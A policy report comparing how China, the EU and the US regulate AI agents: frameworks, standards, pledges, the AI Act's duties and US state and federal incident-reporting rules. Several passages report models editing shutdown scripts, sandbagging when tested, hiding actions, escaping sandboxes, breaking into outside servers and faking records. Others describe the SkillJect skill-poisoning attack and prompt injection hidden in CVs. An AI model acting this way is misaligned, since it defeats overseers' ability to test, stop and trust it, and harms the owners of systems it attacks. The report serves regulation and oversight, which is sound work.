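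Chinese researchers have produced some of the evidence for the tool risk. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* summarises a study of an attack called SkillJect, which hid malicious code in a skill's helper script and added innocent-looking instructions to the skill's documentation that led the agent to run the code. The attack succeeded 95% of the time across four models, compared with 11% for a cruder version that inserted the malicious instructions directly. A filter that reads only the documentation would probably miss the attack.

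None of the four categories specifically covers agents misleading one another, as two agents did in Shapira and colleagues' laboratory. TC260 lists failures that spread through groups of robots, but as a risk of robots rather than software agents.

### Models that evade shutdown and deceive testers

TC260 lists misalignment among the risks that come from the model itself, under behaviour that departs from expectations, so it too falls outside the four agent risks. To finish a task, a model may take permissions or outside resources without authorisation, deceive the people evaluating it, hide what it can do, or refuse a user's instructions.

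A boxed passage gives examples from industry reports. Some models that were told to shut down altered or disabled the shutdown script and kept working. Some detected that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable result. Others broke out of a test environment to raise their scores and entered real outside systems, which matches what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face.

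A separate entry, under threats to network security, covers agents that choose to attack computer systems in order to carry out a user's legitimate request.

TC260 names no models or companies and gives no rates, so these passages add no new evidence on how often such things happen. But the behaviour they describe would make testing, one of China's main remedies, less reliable. In *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), an article on the state radio broadcaster's website, 央广网, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes a system that combines companies' self-assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. These three layers should catch a company that cuts corners, but a model that recognises tests could fool all three in the same way.

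Some of the tests also don't exist yet. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, told the broadcaster that China urgently needs regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components, and weak guardrails in models.

### What changed from version to version

TC260 has published a new version of its safety framework every September since 2024. The first, *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), was partly a diplomatic document, meant to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative and build agreement among governments. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes Version 1.0 as closer to a "declaration" of goals and principles.

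Version 2.0 went into more detail. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) counts nearly thirty risks in it, with new or fuller treatment of open-source models, job losses, and help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Version 2.0 also proposed "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

| | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
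|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | No separate category | No separate category | Four risks and an appendix |
| Loss of control | A future AI might gather resources, copy itself and seek power | Adds a sudden leap in intelligence, and a principle of preventing loss of control | Adds behaviour already seen in tests, and names agents in the principle |
| Grading | The idea of grading AI systems | Five levels of risk, judged by three factors | Keeps the three factors |

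The row on loss of control draws partly on The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). TC260 has moved from describing what AI might do one day to listing what models have done. This gives engineers specific behaviors to test for, such as an agent editing a shutdown script, which is easier than testing whether a later system will seek power.

Version 2.0 has five risk levels, from "low" to "extremely serious", according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a notice from a European project that follows Chinese standards. The level depends on where people use the AI, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. A hospital agent would score high on the first factor even with few users, and a booking agent might reach a higher level once it had a hundred million users.

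The 2025 grading scheme does not treat an agent's permissions as a separate factor. An assistant with modest ability and a few thousand users might therefore get a low grade even if it can empty their bank accounts, unless the assessor counts that access as part of the setting. Sheehan and Singer found the scheme "relatively high-level", and TC260 expected each sector's regulators to adapt it, so health and financial regulators could treat the same general-purpose agent quite differently.

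### Are quotas and an off-switch enough?

Some people in China think loss of control deserves less attention. In May, Geopolitechs described sceptics who would rely on quotas, permissions and an off-switch. They argue that an agent can't do much without computing power, credit or access, and that these limits don't depend on the agent having good goals.

Other Chinese experts take the risk more seriously. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called the 2025 framework's focus on keeping AI under human control a "major leap", China Daily reported. In late 2025 an expert at a leading national security think tank warned that humans could lose control of AI, according to *AI Safety in China #23*. President Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control". TC260 says in the preface to version 3.0 that AI has begun to show signs of improving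 itself, and that people may be unable to predict or control the pace and direction of this improvement.

The two camps may partly mean different things by "loss of control". The term can refer to an agent that spends a few days doing what its operator has forbidden, or to machines that compete with humanity for power. People have observed the first but only predicted the second. The sceptics' argument is strongest against the prediction and weaker against some of the smaller cases.

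A quota works only if the agent can't get resources elsewhere, and OpenAI's agents used other people's accounts. Someone also has to know when to press the off-switch, and OpenAI overlooked warnings for weeks. The switch has to be out of the agent's reach, which is why the reports of edited shutdown scripts matter. OpenAI stopped its agents soon after it understood what they were doing, which supports the sceptics.

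Open models are the hardest case for the sceptics. TC260 acknowledges that users can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards and that a developer can't fix every copy at once. For the same reason, no developer can switch off every copy. Many of the leading open models are Chinese, so this matters more to China than to most countries.

These doubts about loss of control also arose before several Chinese models behaved in worrying ways. The Straits Times reports that in August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a testing sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute. The Star's *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (2026) reports that agents running on Chinese models have learnt to deceive, get around restrictions and conceal failure.

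Some Chinese researchers are looking for finer controls than an off-switch. AIR, a system from Tianjin University, monitors an agent as it works, guides it through containing and repairing any damage, and writes a new rule to prevent a repeat. In tests on coding, computer-use and robot agents, it succeeded more than 90% of the time at each of these steps. But AIR makes repairs through the agent's own tools, so it seems better suited to accidents than to an agent that is hiding something.

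### Which standards are finished

A framework can ask providers to limit an agent's permissions, while a standard can define which actions count as sensitive and how to test whether the agent asks before taking one. China has at least one finished standard for agents, *Security requirements for action of artificial intelligence agent*. The China Software Industry Association (中国软件行业协会) issued it on 10 October 2025, and it took effect the same day. It is an association standard, so companies choose whether to adopt it.

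TC260's own standards for agents are at an earlier stage. In spring 2026, the committee published a 90-page study of agent security, covering what an agent perceives, plans, remembers and does. The study identifies 11 threats and proposes countermeasures for each. Most of the threats are near-term problems, such as data leaks and unauthorised tool use. The study also includes limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which suggests some concern about keeping agents under human control.

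The study proposes eight new standards and prioritises six for the next one to two years. First on the list is a general security framework for agents, and the others cover testing, secure connections between agents, collaboration among agents and the classification of agent applications. If TC260 completes them, they will address failures between agents more directly than the four categories in China's safety framework do. Concordia AI, which summarised the study in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, belongs to TC260's working group on AI safety, so it knows the process well but isn't a detached critic.

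Several other projects overlap with this one. In *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, Chen (2026) reports on a state-led benchmark for models that addresses data leaks and false output, which affect chatbots as much as agents. In *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose 55 measures of agent security in four groups. They work at China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company, and submitted the proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes international internet standards. In November, AiSeek described plans for a much wider set of safety standards in *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a digest of news reports, but found no timetable.

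| Document | Who is behind it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements for agent behaviour | China Software Industry Association | Finished and in effect since October 2025, voluntary |
| Study of agent security | TC260 | Published in spring 2026, research only |
| Framework 3.0 | TC260 | Published in September 2026, guidance |
| Eight agent standards | TC260 | Proposed in spring 2026, six with priority |
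| Standard for grading AI applications | TC260 | Call for drafters in September 2025 |
| Benchmark for model safety | Chinese authorities | Work under way in July 2026 |
| Benchmark with 55 measures for agents | China Mobile staff | Draft, expires in January 2027 |
| Safety standards from development to deployment | Chinese authorities | Planned, no timetable |

### Two industry pledges

While TC260 works on standards, Chinese companies have made pledges. In July 2026, the China Internet Association released a pact on how agents collect, process and use personal information. Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance's cloud business Volcengine and 27 other companies were among the first to sign, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026).

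The Personal Information Protection Law already applies to companies, whether or not they have signed the pact. The pact could still be useful if it settles details the law leaves open, such as how long an agent may store a passport number after a trip.

Twenty founding organisations released a broader Self-Discipline Convention on AI Agent Development on 4 November at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, leads the group, which includes Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists the convention's eight commitments. Four cover trust, security, internal governance and user protection. The other four would mainly help the market grow: shared infrastructure,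 compatibility between different companies' agents, use in industry and wider access.

Neither pledge appears to be backed by much enforcement. The convention's founders agreed to oversight by industry associations and the public, but ChinaTechNews describes no audits, reporting deadlines or penalties, and TechNode mentions none for the July pact. The public also can't easily supervise an agent, because a user can see that it overpaid for a trip but not whether it copied the contents of a mailbox while booking it.

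Huawei and Xiaomi, two of the founders, have another reason to keep their promises. They need permits to sell their phones, and the ministry that issues the permits also oversees the institute that was the convention's lead author. Two days after the convention came out, the ministry announced the binding requirements for phones with preinstalled agents. The timing doesn't prove that anyone coordinated the two documents, but a phone maker would be unwise to ignore the institute's recommendations.

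### How a voluntary text becomes a duty

The labelling of AI-generated content is the clearest precedent for advice becoming an enforceable requirement, a change that took about two years. TC260 published version 1.0 of its framework in September 2024 and, four months later, released a draft plan of the technical standards needed to implement it. Sheehan and Singer report that by October 2025 the labelling standards were final and in effect, alongside the 2025 rules that made labels compulsory. A year after that, China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reported that enforcement had intensified, driven by the labelling requirements.

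Standards for agents may not move as quickly as those for content labels. Sheehan and Singer identify control over politically sensitive content as the main motive behind China's binding AI rules, and labels help with that control. Labels are also easy to inspect, because an inspector can see whether a video carries one. It would be much harder to establish that an agent tends to misread its users' intentions.

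China may rely heavily on standards because it has no general AI law. In spring 2026, scholars at Nanjing University proposed a 13-page "basic law" that would leave the details to other regulations, while two articles in state media argued that a systematic law would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology. Under either approach, much of the detail would have to come from texts that are easier to revise than a law.

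A standard can gain force without a new law. A regulator can refer to it in a permit, as the phone notice does when it calls for identity codes based on national standards. A hospital can write it into a purchase contract, so the supplier must comply or lose the sale. Inspectors can measure systems against it, as Wen describes. A court deciding whether a provider was at fault could treat it as evidence of which precautions were possible.

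Requirements on identity and permissions will probably be the first to become binding for agents in general, because they are the easiest for inspectors to check. A tester can give a booking agent a €900 limit, offer it a €970 trip and see whether the payment goes through. No comparable test would settle whether the agent behaves the same way when it doesn't suspect it is being tested.

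## The European Union: applying the AI Act to agents

The European Union has a general law on AI, which China lacks. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, before most of today's agents existed, and has no separate category for them. It applies to them in two ways. A company that offers a general-purpose model has duties for that model, with stricter duties if the model poses "systemic risk", meaning its advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm. A company that offers an agent for a high-risk use, such as hiring or credit scoring, must meet detailed safety requirements for the whole system.

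Both routes can apply to one product. If a software company builds a recruitment agent on an OpenAI model, OpenAI has the model duties and the software company has the system duties. The scope rules, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also cover providers based outside the EU if they sell in the EU.

### Which agents the Act covers

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. The European Commission, the EU's executive, says in its guidance page *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that this definition and the one for general-purpose models are sufficient to cover agents. It also calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary".

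Commentators disagree about whether the AI Act's definition of an AI system is wide enough to cover agents. The lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky has warned that it may not capture agents' autonomous actions, according to *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* (Bertuzzi, 2025). *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) goes through the definition element by element and concludes that an agent satisfies all of it. This reading is more convincing, since an agent that pays for a hotel room clearly influences a virtual environment.

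Determining which agents are high-risk is harder, because this depends mainly on intended use and a general-purpose agent has many uses. *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*, from AAIF, the foundation that now holds the MCP standard, gives the example of an agent that summarises documents, whose classification can change if someone connects it to hiring records and asks it to rank applicants.

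The Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk classification in May 2026. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the draft treats a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A company that advertised its agent to personnel departments could not avoid the high-risk duties just by adding a line to its terms that excludes employment uses.

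### When the duties apply

The EU postponed most of the system duties before they took effect, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

| Date | What starts to apply |
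|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, including harmful manipulation |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses, including recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
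| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Other high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. A provider could therefore benefit from launching a recruitment agent in November 2027 instead of January 2028. The advantage may not last, because agent companies often replace the underlying model, and a regulator could well treat that as a significant change.

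The amendments mention agents once, in a list of codes for the bodies that inspect high-risk systems, which includes "agentic AI" under emerging technologies. But among the high-risk uses listed in the Act, only biometric systems can currently require an outside inspection, so the provider of a recruitment agent would assess its own compliance.

### Duties on the model

Providers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A model's autonomy and use of tools can count towards classifying it as having systemic risk.

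A code of practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details. It lists four risks that every such provider must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Providers must also test models with the tools and scaffolds people are likely to use with them. The code therefore fits the laboratory evidence on agents better than rules that cover only what a model writes.

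The code is voluntary. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not Meta. They write that following the code creates a presumption of compliance with the Act. The preamble to the 2026 amendments contradicts this, describing the codes' legal effect as limited. A provider can rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance, but a regulator doesn't have to presume that the provider complies.

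It is unclear how far these duties apply to a model that its developer never releases, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The duties cover systemic risks that come from a model's development, but the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market.

### What the system duties mean for a fast agent

Suppose a recruitment agent takes 300 steps an hour as it opens applications, compares them with the job description, checks references online and sends e-mails.

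Under Article 9, the agent's provider must run a risk management process throughout the agent's life. Nobody can assess 2,400 steps a day one by one, so the provider would have to assess types of action. Nannini and colleagues recommend starting with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. The inventory goes out of date whenever a customer connects a new tool. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the agent's design or by providing information, which may exclude harm from unforeseen encounters with other agents.

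Record-keeping is the easiest duty for software to perform. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and deployers must keep the logs for at least six months. Our agent would produce about 300,000 entries in that time. Storing them is cheap, but a rejected applicant's lawyer would need to find the few that mattered, and those would be of little use if they showed only "application rejected" and not the text the agent had read at that point.

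Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice problems, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. At 300 steps an hour, approving every step would leave 12 seconds for each and remove most of the reason for using an agent. Approving only irreversible actions looks more practical, because at the 0.8% rate in Anthropic's logs a person would check two or three an hour. But if our agent spends five steps on each application, it makes 60 decisions an hour about people's careers, and a recruiter who reviewed them all would have one minute for each.

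Stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done. If someone stops it after it has sent 80 of 200 rejection e-mails, the remaining applicants are unaffected, but the 80 e-mails already sent cannot be recalled. A safer design would hold all the e-mails until the recruiter had checked a sample.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. An agent that gets 99.9% of its steps right would still make about two mistakes in an eight-hour day, so an accuracy figure means little unless the provider says whether it refers to steps or finished tasks. The article also requires resilience against outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change what the system does. One such attack is prompt injection, for example by hiding an instruction in a CV to rank it first. Since no known defence stops every prompt injection, the provider would need to limit what a hijacked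 agent can do. Nannini and colleagues propose enforcing permissions outside the language model, so that text in a CV could not give the agent access to salary records.

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days of learning of them. These include serious harm to health or property and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, such as discrimination law. The provider must establish a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the harm. With an agent, the cause could be the model, a connector, the employer's settings or all three, and different companies hold the evidence. Discrimination may also be impossible to detect from any single decision, so the provider would have to compare hundreds of rejections to learn that there was an incident to report.

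### The argument that the Act is ill-suited to agents

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act was designed for products that change little after sale, with a clear division of work between the companies involved. An agent's risks depend on its tools, permissions and surroundings, all of which can change after its provider assesses it.

An experiment in which Claude ran an office vending machine illustrates the performance problem. An improved version did much better at Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. An accuracy score from Anthropic's offices would have been of very little use to the newspaper. Accuracy also can't be measured for some tasks because they have no correct answer, such as deciding how to share out limited housing assistance.

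On misuse, they find the code of practice fairly strong on protecting models from theft and controlling who gets access. They consider it weaker once a customer has access, because many safeguards look for individual harmful requests. The 2025 espionage campaign supports this criticism, since the hackers split their work into innocent-looking jobs.

Gardhouse and colleagues also worry that agents will mostly benefit people who can afford them and know how to use them. The Act's provisions on equal access are largely voluntary. This concern is the least persuasive part of their case against the Act, because a law based on product safety is a poor tool for distributing economic gains. Their point about unfair decisions is stronger, because public bodies must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use most high-risk systems, but a private employer doesn't have to do so before using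 a recruitment agent.

Enforcement begins with providers classifying their own systems, which is difficult. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. Supervision is divided between national authorities and the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models and, since the amendments, most systems made by the same corporate group as their underlying model. It therefore supervises ChatGPT Agent, while national authorities supervise a HubSpot agent built on an OpenAI model. Companies that make only the tools an agent uses are mostly outside the Act's categories.

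The authorities may also lack the staff to do this work. The AI Office had about 125 employees in late 2025, across all its tasks. The experts who led the drafting of the code wanted 200 people working on the Act, half of them in the AI safety unit. METR, which concentrates on the risks of agents, had 30 employees. Senior technical jobs at the AI Office paid $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at Britain's AI Security Institute. The amendments call for adequate resources but give no number. The Commission can buy some of the missing expertise, and one of its recent tenders includes work on evaluating agents' safety and security.

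### When human oversight becomes a formality

Even a well-staffed regulator and a conscientious employer may not understand why an agent acted as it did. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that this undermines oversight. Reviewers need to see what a system is doing and have the expertise, authority and time to intervene. To prevent a repeat, they also need to know why it acted. A language model can readily generate an explanation for its decision, but the explanation may have nothing to do with what caused it. Oversight then risks becoming "a performative exercise", in which a company has the right procedures but little control.

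The rules can make this worse. Regulators can easily check whether a company has appointed an overseer and completed its documents, but these steps may not make anyone safer. A company that monitors its agent closely also creates evidence that it knew about a problem, while one that monitors very little can claim it didn't know. Reed and colleagues conclude that companies may therefore prefer not to monitor their agents closely.

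Their argument applies much more to some decisions than to others. A person can block a €970 payment without knowing why the agent chose the hotel, because the amount alone shows that the payment exceeds the limit. A recruiter can't judge a rejection as easily, because its fairness depends on the reasons for it. The employer can still test the agent, for example by submitting the same CV under different names and comparing the results. This wouldn't explain an individual rejection, but it could reveal a pattern that the model's own explanations would leave out.

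The Act also leaves some doubt about who must make oversight work. Gardhouse and colleagues say that providers must design oversight measures but that deployers don't clearly have to implement them. This may overstate the gap, because deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people and suspend the system if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. An employer's duty is vague if the instructions are vague, but if they say that a recruiter must review every rejection, an employer that switches off the review is breaking them.

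### Can guidance and standards fill the gaps?

One argument for the Act is that its wording is deliberately general. Nannini and colleagues point out that lawmakers chose to regulate what systems do so that they wouldn't have to rewrite the law for each new design. A requirement for effective oversight can cover both an agent and a credit-scoring program, if someone works out what effective oversight means for each.

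Technical standards are meant to supply detail that would be too specific for the AI Act itself. A standard could require, for example, that an agent's permissions expire after each task. European standards bodies are writing the standards at the Commission's request, with separate drafts for risk management, cybersecurity, and logging and oversight. They were aiming to finish by the end of 2026. Once the EU has formally listed a finished standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the Act.

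Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways its provider can't trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. Critics could take this as proof that the law doesn't fit the technology, but it could equally mean that the law works, because it would keep such agents out of hiring and credit decisions.

In *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, Hacker and Holweg argue that supervision should shift towards the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates agents and their tools. Standards could adopt this idea without a change in the law.

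But standards can't determine which agents the high-risk duties cover. Under the Act, a personal assistant isn't high-risk merely because it can access its owner's e-mail, files and bank account. The Commission can add uses to the high-risk list only in areas the list already covers, such as employment and education. Classifying agents as high-risk because of their permissions would probably require new legislation.

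### Data protection and liability

Data protection law already applies to agents, whether or not they are high-risk. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data is responsible for what happens to it. Reed and colleagues argue that choosing to use an agent is one of those decisions, so the organisation can't blame the agent's autonomy. After an automated system wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants as suspected fraudsters, the Dutch tax authority offered a similar defence, that no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection authority rejected it.

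The rules are harder to apply when an agent works for a private person. The GDPR exempts purely personal activities, so a traveller who gives an agent a friend's passport number generally has no duties under it, though the agent's provider may have some. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a further problem with an assistant that books medical appointments. It may need to share its user's medical history with the clinic but shouldn't share the user's finances. Companies are supposed to assess risky uses of data in advance, which is difficult if the agent chooses what to share as it works.

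Nannini and colleagues list the revised Product Liability Directive among the laws that agent providers must consider. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software as a product. A victim has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and, if it refuses, presume that the product was defective. They can also presume a defect or causal link that the victim shows is likely but that technical complexity makes excessively difficult to prove.

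This gives victims an advantage over those in China, who generally have to prove fault. But the directive covers only death, injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. A family could claim the cost of recovering holiday photos that its agent deleted, but a company could not claim for a deleted customer database. The directive also excludes free, open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so victims of a program such as OpenClaw might have nobody to claim against under it. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability, which leaves many other claims to national law.

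### The trip to Lisbon

The AI Act does little to help the traveller in Berlin if the agent spends €970 instead of €900. Booking travel is not a listed high-risk use, so Articles 9 to 15 don't apply. The model's developer has its own duties, but a €70 overspend is far too small to be a systemic risk. If the agent phones the hotel, its provider must have designed it to tell the receptionist that an AI is calling, unless this is obvious.

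The Product Liability Directive doesn't help either, because it doesn't cover purely financial losses. The traveller would have to rely on the contract with the provider and on national law. Contract law determines whether the booking itself binds the traveller, a question Hacker and Holweg also examine. If the agent sends the hotel a calendar full of medical appointments, the traveller may have a much better claim under the GDPR, which allows compensation for misuse of personal data.

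### The job application

The AI Act classifies a recruitment agent as high-risk whether it ranks candidates or rejects them outright. From 2 December 2027, the provider must meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, assess the agent's compliance and register the agent in an EU database before selling it. The employer must assign a competent overseer, keep the agent's logs and tell applicants that it is using the agent. A rejected applicant can ask for a clear explanation of the agent's role in the decision.

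An employer that builds its own recruitment tool from a general-purpose agent may take on the provider's duties as well. Under the amended Act, the original provider must then give the employer technical documents, information about known weaknesses and access for testing, unless it clearly ruled out adapting its system for high-risk uses. Employers should therefore read the terms before they give an office assistant access to CVs.

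The GDPR already gives applicants some protection. It restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they significantly affect someone, and a rejection for a job can qualify. Having a recruiter click "approve" may not avoid this rule. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, an agent's ranking could count as the decision if the recruiter almost always follows it. The employer would then need a legal basis, such as the applicant's explicit consent, and would usually have to let the applicant contest the result with a person who has the authority to change it.

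## The United States and countries that rely mainly on guidance

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act. No federal AI law requires a company to register a recruitment agent or assess its risks before selling it there. Federal agencies publish voluntary guidance on agents, a few states regulate the developers of the most powerful models, and ordinary law on contracts, negligence and hacking covers much of the rest. Singapore, Britain and Japan also rely mainly on guidance and existing law, while South Korea has a binding AI law.

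### Federal standards for agents

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes technical standards but does not regulate companies. In February 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) launched a programme on agents. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) divides the programme into three parts. First, NIST will write voluntary guidelines to support industry-led standards. Second, it will work with developers on open protocols for connecting agents. Third, it will research ways for agents to prove their identity, and will develop security tests that buyers could use to compare products.

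NIST began by asking for comments on agent security, due by 9 March, and on a paper about identity and authorisation, due by 2 April. Identity is a sensible place to start because Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had attacked it. But a credential naming an agent's operator helps only if the agent presents it, and OpenAI's agents used other people's accounts.

US government tests have shown that a company can badly underestimate its agent's risk if it relies on older attacks to test it. In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, reported attacks on an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the AgentDojo tasks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while new attacks written for that agent succeeded 81% of the time.

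The White House has also chosen a voluntary approach. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, reports that Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 lets developers of advanced models work with federal agencies on national security assessments and rules out mandatory licensing before release.

### California, New York and Illinois

Binding rules come from the states. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In March 2026, the governor signed an amendment that brought it closer to California's law. Illinois has become the third state with such a law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank report. Its requirement for independent audits distinguishes it from the other states' laws, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

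The California and New York laws apply to "frontier developers", which train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most duties fall on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Neither law imposes duties on a company that only builds a scaffold around someone else's model, or on an employer that uses the finished agent.

Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a large developer must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors, protects its models from theft and responds to incidents. The developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments with each new model. New York requires the same frameworks and reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

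These duties also cover models that a company uses only internally. The framework must address the risk that such a model gets around oversight, and the developer must send the state a summary of its internal risk assessments, by default every three months. California could therefore have asked about the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. It is unclear how far the EU's model duties would have applied to that model.

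The weakness is that each developer writes its own framework. Penalties for breaking promises could encourage companies to promise little or to write vague promises that are hard to violate.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adds a filing requirement. Large developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement that names their owners and contacts. They must also help pay for the office that supervises them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while the law firm Fisher Phillips puts California's maximum at $1 million per violation. OpenAI's heaviest users spent $23,000 a day on agents, and at that rate $3 million would pay for about four months of one researcher's computing.

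### Would the summer's break-ins trigger a report?

Both states require developers to report a "critical safety incident" and define it in the same four ways. The table applies the definition to the Hugging Face break-in.

| What counts as an incident | Does the break-in qualify? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, causing death or injury | No, since no injury is known |
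| Harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | No. An unsupervised cyberattack is the right kind of conduct, but the known damage is far too small |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | No. OpenAI lost control for part of July, but no injury is known |
| A model deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

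The last definition excludes behaviour in a test designed to elicit that kind of deception. OpenAI's agents falsified records during a test designed to measure hacking, so the exclusion probably doesn't apply. OpenAI would have a better argument that the agents were trying to fool a scoring program, not the company's monitoring. A regulator could reply that agents able to break into 41 servers and fake their own records plainly increase the risk of a catastrophe.

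Anthropic's four incidents almost certainly fall outside the definition, because the company found no deception and there are no known injuries. Yet one of its models planted malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. The threshold is too high to include incidents that would give regulators early warning of more serious ones.

California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York gives them 72 hours after they know enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, which leaves a company less room to hold the relevant facts for weeks without concluding that there was an incident. Both states require a report to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

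The public may learn little from these reports, which are exempt from public records requests in both states. California's Office of Emergency Services can share them with lawmakers, though trade secrets may be removed, according to CalMatters (2025). California will publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027 and New York from 2028. It is unclear what consequences a report will have, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Neither law's reporting rules require the developer to tell the victim, so a company in Hugging Face's position could still be left without an explanation.

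### The bills in Congress

The main bill before Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would have made the Hugging Face incident reportable. It requires any loss of control to be reported within 72 hours, whether or not anyone is hurt. But it doesn't define "loss of control", so Anthropic might argue that its models were still carrying out their assigned exercise, only on the wrong machines.

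The bill also goes further than California and New York in checking developers' promises. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need an annual independent audit of whether it follows its framework. For developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, a licensed organisation would also assess whether the framework is good enough. The organisation would report at least every six months and have access to staff, systems and unredacted records. These assessments would address the problem of vague promises, at least for the largest companies.

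The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development or deployment if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. It would also override new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure. States would keep their powers to protect consumers and minors, according to the bill-tracking service BillTrack50. An earlier draft, published in June, would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, ArcaMax reports.

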